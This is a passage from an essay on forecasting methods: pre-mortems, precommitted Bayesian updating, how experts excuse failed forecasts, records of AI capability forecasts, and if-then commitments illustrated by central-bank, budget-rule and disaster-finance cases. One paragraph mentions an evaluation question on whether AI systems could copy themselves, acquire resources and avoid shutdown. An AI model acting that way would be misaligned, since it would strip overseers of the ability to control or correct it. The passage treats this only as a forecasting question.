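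In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar effect with a plan that gave university staff and students five days to change their passwords after a security breach. Of 53 students, those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task (p = .024). In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between people who did a pre-mortem alone and those who did one in a group. This is mildly encouraging for a forecaster who works alone and so can't use a pre-mortem to get colleagues to voice their doubts, but an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

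Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, as they often are. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) describe a study in which finance chiefs gave ranges they were 80 per cent sure would contain the year's stock market return, and only 33 per cent of the ranges did. But the experiments did not measure whether the plans the students were judging succeeded or failed, so the students' lower confidence may have been no more accurate than before.

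The studies closest to forecasting had less encouraging results. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything.

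The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. Luck does decide many basketball games, so some of these explanations may have been true. But luck should matter just as much when a prediction succeeds, and people who imagined success relied on it less as an explanation. Although the pre-mortem lowered confidence, Gandhi and colleagues found no difference in whether participants acted to improve their results, such as by doing research or updating a prediction.

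### Better lists and better results

Some evidence suggests that pre-mortems improve the quality of reasons as well as their number. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop compared the exercise with brainstorming among 101 experienced managers and engineers. According to Collins, teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Expert judges, who did not know which method a team had used, rated more of the pre-mortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible. The scenario was based on a real project in which some serious risks had been missed, and the pre-mortem teams were better at finding those too. This is a much stronger test than counting reasons, because the judges could compare the lists with what had happened. Dickinson also cites an experiment by Trotman and colleagues in which 111 auditors identified more and better fraud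 risks with a pre-mortem than with brainstorming.

EFCOG offers a long record from practice, but it is harder to interpret. In 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, teams listed 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. Of the 425 risks in the projects' formal registers, 74 per cent came from pre-mortems and the rest from later reviews. But the pre-mortem came first, so it was credited with every risk that both methods would have found. Major risks also made up roughly the same share of the later reviews' findings as of the pre-mortems'.

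A good list of reasons for failure does not guarantee a better plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports that teams making computer games produced an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complex, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

The closest thing to evidence that pre-mortems improve outcomes is *Premortem light* (2016), in which 48 army officer cadets at Michigan Tech completed six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors, without taking longer overall. Comparing each team with itself removed differences in ability between teams, but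 the exercises were short and the cadets knew which method they were using.

None of these studies shows that a pre-mortem makes a large project more likely to succeed or a long-range forecast more accurate. Klein's algorithm project went on to do well, but nobody knows how it would have gone if the man who raised the laptop objection had done so later.

### An invented AI example

To see what the exercise could add to a forecast, consider an example with made-up numbers. In January, METR's 80 per cent time horizon, a measure of software task length also used in grading AI 2027, stands at 8 hours. A forecaster expects it to double every six months and reach 32 hours by the end of December. She is 80 per cent confident that it will then be between 25 and 40 hours.

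She first imagines that her forecast was far too slow and the horizon reached 120 hours, then that it was far too fast and the horizon reached only 9 hours. For each cause of failure she thinks of, she writes down something she could observe before December.

| Imagined result | Possible cause | Sign to record |
|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | AI takes over much of the research on its successors | A leading developer reports that AI leads most of its research projects |
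| 120 hours | A new training method makes long tasks much easier | Two models in a row each more than double the previous record |
| 120 hours | She gave too much weight to old models when she estimated the trend | The horizon is above 22 hours at the end of June |
| 9 hours | Shortages of chips or electricity delay training | Two leading developers postpone large data centres by six months or more |
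| 9 hours | Governments block the release of the best models | A developer withholds a finished model on official orders |
| 9 hours | The test has too few long tasks to measure further progress | METR publishes only a lower limit for the best model |
| 9 hours | She mistook a brief spurt for a trend | The horizon is below 11 hours at the end of June |

Two of the seven causes are her own mistakes. Given what Gandhi and colleagues found, she might have left these out if she had not made a point of including at least one for each direction. The shortage of long tasks would stop the test from measuring progress without stopping the progress itself, so she should name a fallback measure.

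She may also realise from the list that her range is too narrow. Suppose that after writing it she gives a 15 per cent chance to more than 64 hours, which would take a doubling every four months. An 80 per cent range should leave only 10 per cent above its upper end, so she has to raise hers beyond 64. If she also gives a 15 per cent chance to less than 16 hours, she has to lower the bottom end below 16.

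Those probabilities are still guesses, and someone who has just written a vivid story about a chip shortage may overrate its chances. Soll and colleagues say only that imagining that a plan has already failed should "in principle" reduce excessive optimism, and that more research is needed. They report better evidence for the simpler method of asking separately for low, middle and high estimates (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) instead of a single range. This raised the share of ranges that contained the true answer by about 20 percentage points. The forecaster could use both methods, using the pre-mortem to find reasons for the low and high estimates.

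She can also use the signs as alarm conditions for reviewing the forecast, or for acting if she has promised to. She can check the two June figures on a fixed date, but the other signs need a source and a deadline before anyone else could judge whether they had appeared.

### How reasons become excuses

Suppose the horizon reaches only 12 hours in December. The forecast was wrong, and nothing in the table changes that. But two developers did postpone their data centres, so she says her view of AI was sound and an outside shock she had foreseen got in the way. Because she wrote the list in January, this excuse looks more respectable than one she thought of in December.

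A long list of possible causes makes such an excuse easy to find. A list of 18 is about average for the game developers. If each cause has an independent 20 per cent chance of happening, whether or not the forecast is right, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8¹⁸, or 98 per cent. The forecaster could therefore nearly always point to a warning that came true, even if it had little to do with her error.

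She can limit this by recording how large an effect she expects from each cause. If she wrote in January that postponed data centres would lower her forecast from 32 hours to 24, and the horizon reaches only 12, the postponements explain 8 of the 20 missing hours. Her resolution criteria should also state which events, if any, would void the forecast. If it fails because of any other cause on the list, it still counts as a miss.

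Publishing the whole list would also give critics material to use against the forecast. Miller and Rosenblum feared something similar for defence strategies. A forecasting team could hold the session privately, then register the revised forecast, the signs and their expected effects without saying who raised which objection.

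## Committing in advance to change one's mind

A registered forecast records the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, but not what she would conclude from the outcome. Suppose she gave an AI system a 20 per cent chance of passing a professional exam, and it passes. Anyone can score the forecast, but it doesn't show whether she should now expect AI to be able to do the job too. For that, she also needs a written commitment, made before the exam, on how far a pass or a failure would change her belief that AI can do the job.

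### A worked update

Suppose the larger claim is that within five years AI systems will be able to do most of a junior accountant's work. The forecaster gives it a 25 per cent chance. She puts the chance of a pass by December at 50 per cent if the claim is true and 10 per cent if it is false.

Her overall chance of a pass is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.20, which matches the 20 per cent she registered. If it had not matched, at least one of her numbers would have been wrong, and she could have corrected it before the result.

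Under Bayes' rule, her new belief is the share of the result's total probability that comes from the case where the claim is true. After a pass it is 0.125 / 0.20, or 62.5 per cent. If no system passes, it is 0.125 / 0.80, or about 16 per cent. Weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, the two new beliefs average exactly 25 per cent, her starting point. So she cannot consistently write that a pass would make her more confident while a failure would change nothing.

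If a system passes and she would rather not move to 62.5 per cent, she has to change one of the numbers she gave in January.

| Position | Chance of a pass if the claim is true | Chance of a pass if it is false | Implied forecast of a pass | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she wrote in January | 50% | 10% | 20% | 62.5% |
| "Systems that can't do the job were quite likely to pass" | 50% | 40% | 42.5% | 29% |
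| "The exam has nothing to do with the job" | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% |

The first excuse contradicts her registered forecast, because anyone who believed it in January should have put the chance of a pass at 42.5 per cent. The second excuse is consistent with a forecast of 20 per cent, and only the two separate probabilities show that it is an excuse. Without them, she could decide afterwards that the exam was irrelevant.

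She may still have good reason to depart from her numbers. If the exam questions turn out to have been in the system's training data, the evidence is a pass on a leaked exam. She never considered that case, so she needs new probabilities for it. But she should check for a leak because the rules she wrote in January require it, not because she dislikes the result.

Each of her two promised beliefs is a conditional forecast, meaning a probability that applies only if something else happens. Forecasters should be careful when they get such forecasts from an AI system. The blogger Scott Alexander spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, and his *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems the institute had tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought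 the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

### How political experts defended failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting dated probabilities from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In part of this work, he also asked experts how confident they were in their own account of the forces at work in a country, and how likely various outcomes were if that account, or a rival one, was correct. He could then use Bayes' rule to calculate from an expert's own answers how much the expert should revise that confidence once the outcome was known.

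Most of the experts did not change their estimates enough. Tetlock divided them into "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate contradictions, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. According to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by a result moved their estimates about 59 per cent of the prescribed amount, and hedgehogs 19 per cent. In the accounting example, where the estimate should have risen from 25 to 62.5 per cent, a fox would have reached about 47 per cent and a hedgehog only 32. In some exercises hedgehogs moved their estimates in the wrong direction. So people may fail to make an update even after supplying every number it requires.

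Tetlock catalogued how the experts defended themselves. The table applies his categories to AI forecasts and adds what a forecaster who sincerely uses each defence must also accept.

| Defence | How it might sound | What she must then accept |
|---|---|---|
| The condition was not met | "I assumed chip exports would continue" | The forecast would also have been void if it had come true |
| An outside shock | "Nobody could have allowed for the war" | Shocks happen, so her next range should be wider |
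| Almost right | "It missed the pass mark by one point" | A pass by one point would have been almost wrong |
| Only the timing was off | "It will pass next year" | A new deadline, and a heavier loss of confidence if it fails again |
| The subject is unpredictable | "AI can't be forecast" | Her successful forecasts deserve less credit too |
| The right mistake | "Better to overestimate a danger" | Her number was partly a warning, so readers should not use it as a probability |
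| Bad luck | "I said 20 per cent, not zero" | Of all the events she gives 20 per cent, about a fifth should happen |

Any of these arguments can be true. Experts who had expected Canada to break up could point out that Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by just over one percentage point, and a forecaster who thought a break-up likely was surely less wrong than the outcome alone suggests. But Tetlock's experts used such arguments selectively: those who had been wrong often said they had been almost right, while those who had been right seldom said they had been almost wrong. If close calls are informative, they should lower the confidence of experts who were right about as much as they protect the confidence of those who were wrong.

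*Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, a 2002 chapter on the same research, separates whether these defences are rational from how well they protect an expert's confidence. Experts with a strong taste for simple, settled explanations were more overconfident and clung to their beliefs more stubbornly. This fits the difference between foxes and hedgehogs, but it does not prove that any particular excuse was dishonest, since a hedgehog's theory may sometimes be right and the surprising event a fluke.

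The timing defence comes up often in arguments about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with events and finds that the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. He thinks readers would have done quite well to assume that whatever these executives promised in six months would take six to 18 months. A year's delay hardly matters to someone deciding whether to prepare for a technology at all, but a forecast that takes three times as long to come true may be useless to an investor or a regulator with a fixed deadline. A forecaster can give probabilities for several dates to settle beforehand how much lateness she will excuse.

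### What psychologists did with replication results

Tetlock's experts forecast events that happen only once. Replications give a cleaner test of whether people revise their beliefs, because another laboratory repeats the same experiment. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) examines how far psychologists change their minds after learning of a replication.

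Participants read summaries of three published experiments that large teams were about to repeat. For each, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, meaning that the averages of the two groups differed by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Some participants, chosen at random, also read how the repeat experiment would work and stated what they would believe after each of six possible results. Between 12 and 18 months later, participants saw the real results and gave new estimates. McDiarmid reminded them of the original experiment but not of their own earlier answers. He analysed the answers of 1,096 of the 1,820 people who completed the first stage.

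For comparison, he calculated what a perfect user of Bayes' rule would have concluded. He turned each person's first answers into a bell curve of possible effect sizes and averaged it with the new result, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. In his example, someone's best guess is an effect of 0.25, and she is 85 per cent sure that the effect exceeds 0.1, a size he treats as trivial. The repeat experiment finds 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Because this result is much more precise than her guess, the combined estimate falls to about 0.07, and she should be only 27 per cent sure that the effect is more than trivial.

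| Average belief that the effect was more than trivial | Before | What they predicted they would believe | After | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the new result should have lowered it | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| When the new result should have raised it | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists moved about 60 per cent of the way to the model's answer when the new evidence counted against an effect, and about 40 per cent when it supported one. The first figure is close to that of Tetlock's foxes, but Tetlock based his calculation on what experts had said an outcome would mean, while McDiarmid's model treats the new experiment as a direct test of the old effect. Someone who doubts that the two experiments measured the same thing should move less than the model does. McDiarmid therefore looked separately at cases where people gave the new experiment top marks for quality and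 similarity. Their estimates still fell short of the model's, ending at 17 per cent where the model gave 4, and at 83 per cent where it gave 98. Some of this shortfall is probably a real failure to update enough, though people who gave top marks on a three-point scale could still have had reasonable doubts.

Participants changed their beliefs at least as much as they had promised, though McDiarmid had expected them to change less. He also found little sign of self-serving reasoning. Participants hardly became more critical of an experiment's methods after an unwelcome result. Those who were personally invested in an effect lowered their confidence more than others did, mainly because they had started higher, but they ended very slightly more confident than others who had started at the same level. People who rated themselves experts on bias updated no better than anyone else.

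These results are a problem for precommitted updates, because the psychologists would have finished further from the model's answer if they had been bound by their predictions. The updates they predicted were too small, especially after good news, when they predicted a rise of 2 points but made one of 12. A forecaster should therefore calculate her promised update from separate probabilities, as in the accounting example, instead of guessing the final number. If she then departs from it in either direction, she should explain why.

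The study included a group that made no predictions, partly to find out whether predicting changes how people update. The thesis reports no statistical test of the difference between the groups, so it leaves open whether the commitment itself affected updating.

### Whether predicting first makes people more open

Two other experiments made that comparison over a much shorter time. In *The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum*, 704 people in the first experiment and 1,073 in the second rated how believable they found a set of statements. Some then predicted the evidence bearing on each statement and immediately learned the correct answer, while others only saw the evidence. Everyone then rated the statements again. The further off a prediction was, the more the person's belief changed. PsyPost's *Psychologists have found that triggering large prediction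 errors helps to change false beliefs* reports that people who had made predictions were more likely to update their beliefs than those who had not, and that this was about equally true of Democrats and Republicans.

This is good evidence that being visibly wrong gets people's attention. But the participants had no professional reputation at stake, and they had no time to forget their predictions or build a defence of them. An AI forecaster may have a year or more to do both.

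Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported in 2019 that taking part in forecasting tournaments made people's political attitudes more moderate. This is plausible, because tournaments reward people for putting numbers on their opinions and admitting uncertainty. But moderation is a poor measure of good updating, since someone who gave a 2 per cent chance to an event that then happened may need to adopt a view that looked extreme the year before.

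### What would have moved the two camps on AI risk

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, published an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together. The aim was to get 22 people who disagreed about AI to name the evidence that would change their minds. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent.

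The sceptics and the concerned group looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar evaluation group, would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on their own estimates, the participants could expect the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of roughly 20. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. Their forecasts were closer for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance and the concerned group 40 per cent.

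The disappointing 5 per cent has a partly mathematical explanation. Suppose both groups agree that some alarming discovery would be five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. After the discovery, Bayes' rule takes the concerned group from 20 to about 56 per cent and the sceptics from 0.12 to about 0.6 per cent. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 55, even though the groups interpret the evidence identically. To bring the sceptics up to the concerned group's original 20 per cent, the discovery would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, and few events before 2030 could be that informative.

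If two people commit in advance to how they will update on a piece of evidence, their commitments can show whether they disagree about what the evidence means or only in their starting beliefs. The commitments also give each person fair grounds to complain if the other doesn't update as promised, but they can't be expected to produce agreement.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record of ordinary forecasts. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than actually occurred.

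| What AI systems achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance specialists gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

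For an observer who had trusted both groups equally, the Olympiad result alone favours the specialists by 3.7 to 1, because they gave it 3.7 times the probability that the other group did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1. But these results are probably no more independent of one another than the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, so the right ratio is likely to be much nearer to 3.7 to 1.

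Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not simply underrate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

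The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of long-term risk. This is a weak test of whether accuracy about AI is related to worry about it, because many of the 38 questions were not about AI. Still, it means critics can't easily infer from superforecasters' missed benchmark predictions that their low estimates of AI risk by 2100 are also wrong. A superforecaster would have given critics a basis for that inference if she had written down in 2022 how much an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 would change her estimate of AI risk.

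### An expert panel asked twice

Since the summer of 2025, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Outcomes have already exceeded several of its forecasts for the end of 2026.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of that forecast. The jump is less dramatic when counted in problems. According to a note beneath the institute's post, the section had 15 problems. GPT-5.2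 solved five, and the four leading models before it had solved three between them.

By April 2026 the panel's forecasts were closer to events, but progress soon outpaced them. The median expert forecast that METR's 80 per cent time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd, who is on the panel, adds that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark in 2026 was 32 per cent, higher than most panellists', but the best score had reached 94 per cent by September.

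Todd's account of his errors contrasts usefully with Tetlock's defences. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark as small, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. He says that he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Such an explanation is more than an excuse if it changes the next forecast, which readers can check. He also reports an error in the other direction, a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that will probably prove too high.

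Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale ranks inventions by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The panel's members gave a probability to each level that AI might reach by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who replied both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual answers moved more than the averages did. About 15 per cent of participants raised their answers by more than one level, 11 per cent lowered them by more than one, and the other 74 per cent stayed within one level of their first answer.

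We cannot tell from the two sets of answers whether a rise of 0.2 was too small, because the panellists did not state in 2025 how much a given benchmark result would raise their estimate. Tetlock could describe his hedgehogs as moving 19 per cent of the prescribed amount only because he had asked them for the numbers needed to calculate it. Without such numbers, a critic could point to the benchmarks and call the panellists stubborn, and a panellist could reply that a programming score has little to do with how much AI will change society by 2040, since companies and governments adapt slowly.

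### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest error concerns the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected an AI to solve a long-standing problem of this kind in about 27 years. Todd reports that a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054, so the expected date had not come any closer. Todd writes that in September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years.

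The result came about 28 years before the researchers' median date, which is only the date by which they thought a solution as likely as not. If they had thought a solution equally likely in every year, a median 29 years away would imply a chance of about 4 per cent by September 2026. They probably expected the chance to start lower and rise, which would make that figure smaller. A forecast of 4 per cent is a bad miss but not an absurd one, and other forecasters did little better. Todd gave 7 per cent to a solution by December 2027, and Alexander writes that even in the summer of 2026 the leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of one that year at 5 per cent.

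LEAP's experts had been more optimistic, though about an easier target. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year for 15 years, that is about 6 per cent a year.

Repeated errors in the same direction, unlike a single miss, can show that a forecaster updates too little. A forecaster who has fully absorbed each surprise should be as likely to be too high next time as too low. Alexander observes that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year, which suggests that they updated too little after each surprise. He adds that some experts deny there is a problem. The evidence is limited, because there have been only a few years to judge from and forecasts made in the same year tend to fail together. Progress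 also sped up, so forecasters who had learned the right lesson from the old trend would still have predicted too little. The pattern also doesn't hold for every subject. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. The AI Digest survey for 2025 also came close on several benchmarks.

### The missing comparison group

These records show that forecasters underestimated AI on many tests and by how much, but they provide much less evidence about post hoc rationalisation. A researcher who expected 2054 may now say that the Navier–Stokes problem was unusually suited to machines, which could be a reasonable lesson or an evasion. Testing whether writing forecasts down makes evasion less common would require a comparison with similar people who wrote nothing down, but everyone in the 2022 tournament, LEAP and the 2024 survey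 gave forecasts. People who agree to join a forecasting panel may also already be unusually willing to admit mistakes.

LEAP could run the comparison by adapting McDiarmid's design. Before a set of benchmark results came out, it would randomly assign its members to three groups. The first would make no forecast of the results, the second would forecast them, and the third would forecast them and also state the probabilities needed to update a forecast of AI's effect by 2040. After the results, all three groups would answer the question about 2040 and say how informative they thought the benchmarks were. If the first group called the benchmarks uninformative mainly when the results were unwelcome, and the third did so less often, the commitment would have worked. The institute would need to ask everyone beforehand how much they trusted each benchmark, because otherwise it could not tell whether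 people had doubted a benchmark all along or were making excuses after seeing the results. Answering that question is itself a small commitment, so the first group would be partly committed too, and the experiment would tend to understate the benefit.

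## Committing in advance to act at a threshold

A forecaster who promises to revise her beliefs risks little more than embarrassment, but keeping a promise to act can take a lot of money or time. Suppose she forecasts a 20 per cent chance that an AI system will pass the exam by December. An accountancy firm that follows her forecasts makes an if-then commitment: "If one passes, we will stop recruiting trainees until we have reviewed how we train them." The firm can break this promise, whereas a forecast can only turn out to be wrong. The firm can sensibly make the promise even if it thinks a pass is unlikely.

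The promise alone doesn't stop the firm from changing its mind, so it needs a precommitment device, an arrangement that limits or penalises a later change. For example, the firm could give a solicitor £50,000 to pass on to charity if the firm recruits trainees before finishing the review. AI companies that publish if-then commitments usually rely on a weaker penalty, the damage to their reputation if they break their word.

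### Promises that are best to make but not to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government may break even a promise it was right to make. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government wants nobody to live. To use invented figures, suppose living there is worth £10 million to the people who would move in, flood defences cost £30 million, and floods would do £50 million of damage to undefended houses.

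If people believe that the government will never build defences, they stay away, because they would gain £10 million and lose £50 million. The government therefore announces that it will build none. But if people build houses anyway, defences costing £30 million will prevent £50 million of damage, so the government is better off building them. If people foresee this, they move in, and the country spends £30 million for a benefit of £10 million.

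Economists call this time inconsistency. The government breaks its word because the best choice changes once the houses exist, not because it has learned anything new or is weak or dishonest. It can get the better result only by giving up the choice, for example by banning houses on the plain. An AI company that promises to withhold a model until its safeguards are ready faces a similar temptation. The promise is worth making early because it pushes staff to finish the safeguards in time. If the safeguards are late anyway, the company bears the whole burden of waiting, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

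Smokers who want to quit have this problem with their future selves. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a commitment contract in the Philippines. They offered randomly chosen smokers a savings account where they could deposit their own money for six months. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got the money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11 per cent accepted. Even so, smokers offered the account, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months.

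If the offer did nothing for the people who refused it, the effect on those who signed was about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11), which is large for a small deposit. The contract left little room for excuses, because a laboratory test decided whether someone had quit and the bank already had the money. But nearly nine in ten smokers turned it down, so a voluntary device can work well for the people who use it and still change little overall.

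### The Bank of England's unemployment threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England's interest rate was 0.5 per cent and unemployment was 7.8 per cent. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee announced that it did not intend to raise the rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent. It hoped that people would borrow and spend more if they knew that rates would stay low. Three conditions could cancel the guidance, including the committee coming to expect inflation of 2.5 per cent or more 18 to 24 months ahead. The committee stressed that 7 per cent was a threshold for reconsidering the rate and would not automatically trigger a rise.

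The committee expected unemployment to stay above 7 per cent until about the middle of 2016. It had already fallen to 7.1 per cent in the three months to November 2013. In February 2014 the committee replaced the guidance with a vaguer version based on spare capacity, meaning how much the economy could grow before it pushed up inflation. The committee judged spare capacity from many indicators. It did not raise the rate until November 2017, when unemployment was a little over 4 per cent.

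The committee kept its promise not to raise the rate while unemployment was above 7 per cent, but the threshold still failed. The committee had chosen unemployment as a sign of spare capacity, and had expected workers to become more productive as the economy recovered, so that firms could grow for a while without hiring many people. Instead, productivity stayed weak, firms hired quickly, and unemployment reached the threshold while the committee still thought the economy needed low rates.

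The committee had learned something new about what the measure meant, so this was not time inconsistency. If it had promised to raise rates at 7 per cent, it would have had to choose between breaking its word and doing what it believed was harmful. Its flexibility avoided that choice, but someone who took out a loan in August 2013 learned little from the figure about when rates would rise. The committee could have made the guidance more durable by stating beforehand what it would do if unemployment fell much earlier than expected while productivity stayed low, a case that a pre-mortem might have suggested.

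### Budget rules that depend on official forecasts

Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national income. A government above the limit has to plan how to get back under it, and the plan depends on a growth forecast, because a growing economy brings in more tax. In a typical European country, each extra percentage point of growth reduces the deficit by roughly half a percentage point of national income. A growth forecast that is two points too high can therefore make a future deficit of 4 per cent look like 3 per cent.

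In *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that governments' budget forecasts were too optimistic on average, particularly in booms. Eurozone governments were especially optimistic when their deficits were over the 3 per cent limit, and repeatedly predicted rapid improvements that did not happen. The rule required them to plan for a smaller deficit, and changing the forecast was easier than changing the budget.

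The limit may not have caused the optimism, since governments with large deficits may also face economic trouble that is hard to predict. But the bias was smaller in eurozone countries where an independent fiscal body supplied forecasts. Those countries might have been more careful anyway, though the finding fits the idea that a government should not produce the number used to judge whether it is keeping its own rule. Chile goes further by asking panels of independent experts to estimate the long-run copper price and the economy's trend growth, on which its budget rule depends.

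Enforcement was also weak. In November 2003 the European Commission wanted to step up proceedings against France and Germany for breaking the deficit limit, but the member states' finance ministers put them on hold. Ministers whose countries might later break the limit had good reason to be lenient. An AI developer that decides whether its model has reached a threshold has even more control over the outcome than those governments had, because it also writes the rule.

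### Disaster money released by a forecast

Relief agencies usually raise money after a disaster, so the help comes late. Some now agree in advance to release a fixed sum if a forecast passes a set level. In Bangladesh in July 2020, flood forecasts led the World Food Programme to send about $53 each to more than 23,000 households. A forecast about ten days ahead put staff on standby, and another about five days ahead released the money.

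Ashley Pople and colleagues evaluated the scheme in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021). Households that received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that did not. Three months later they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer assets. The agency did not choose the households at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. The study also did not compare the scheme with the same money paid later, so it gives more direct evidence for the benefit of cash during a flood than for the benefit of the trigger.

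Acting on a forecast means sometimes paying for a flood that never comes. If an early payment costs £1 million and would prevent £3 million of harm in a flood, paying is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of a flood is above one in three. An agency that pays when the chance of a flood is 40 per cent, using accurate forecasts, will face false alarms six times out of ten, but its payments will still prevent more harm on average than they cost. Donors who see several payments in a row without a flood may conclude that the trigger is broken, so the agency needs to publish the expected number of false alarms in advance. The standby stage also helps, because a false alarm then costs very little.

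A trigger can also miss a disaster. Malawi had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that bases payouts on a rainfall model. In the 2016 drought, the model estimated that about 20,000 people were affected, too few for a payout, although more than six million needed food aid. The model had assumed a slower-growing kind of maize than many farmers had planted. The insurer corrected the assumption and paid about $8 million, but not until months after Malawi had declared an emergency. Malawi would have received nothing if the insurer had held to the original model, but a contract that allowed such corrections more freely might have led to arguments over every claim. The parties would have done better to check the crop assumptions before the season, when neither side knew which assumptions would favour it.

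The Bangladesh trigger had advantages that few AI commitments share. The World Food Programme had arranged the money beforehand, the households could not influence the forecast, and within days everyone could see whether the flood had come.

### If-then commitments for AI

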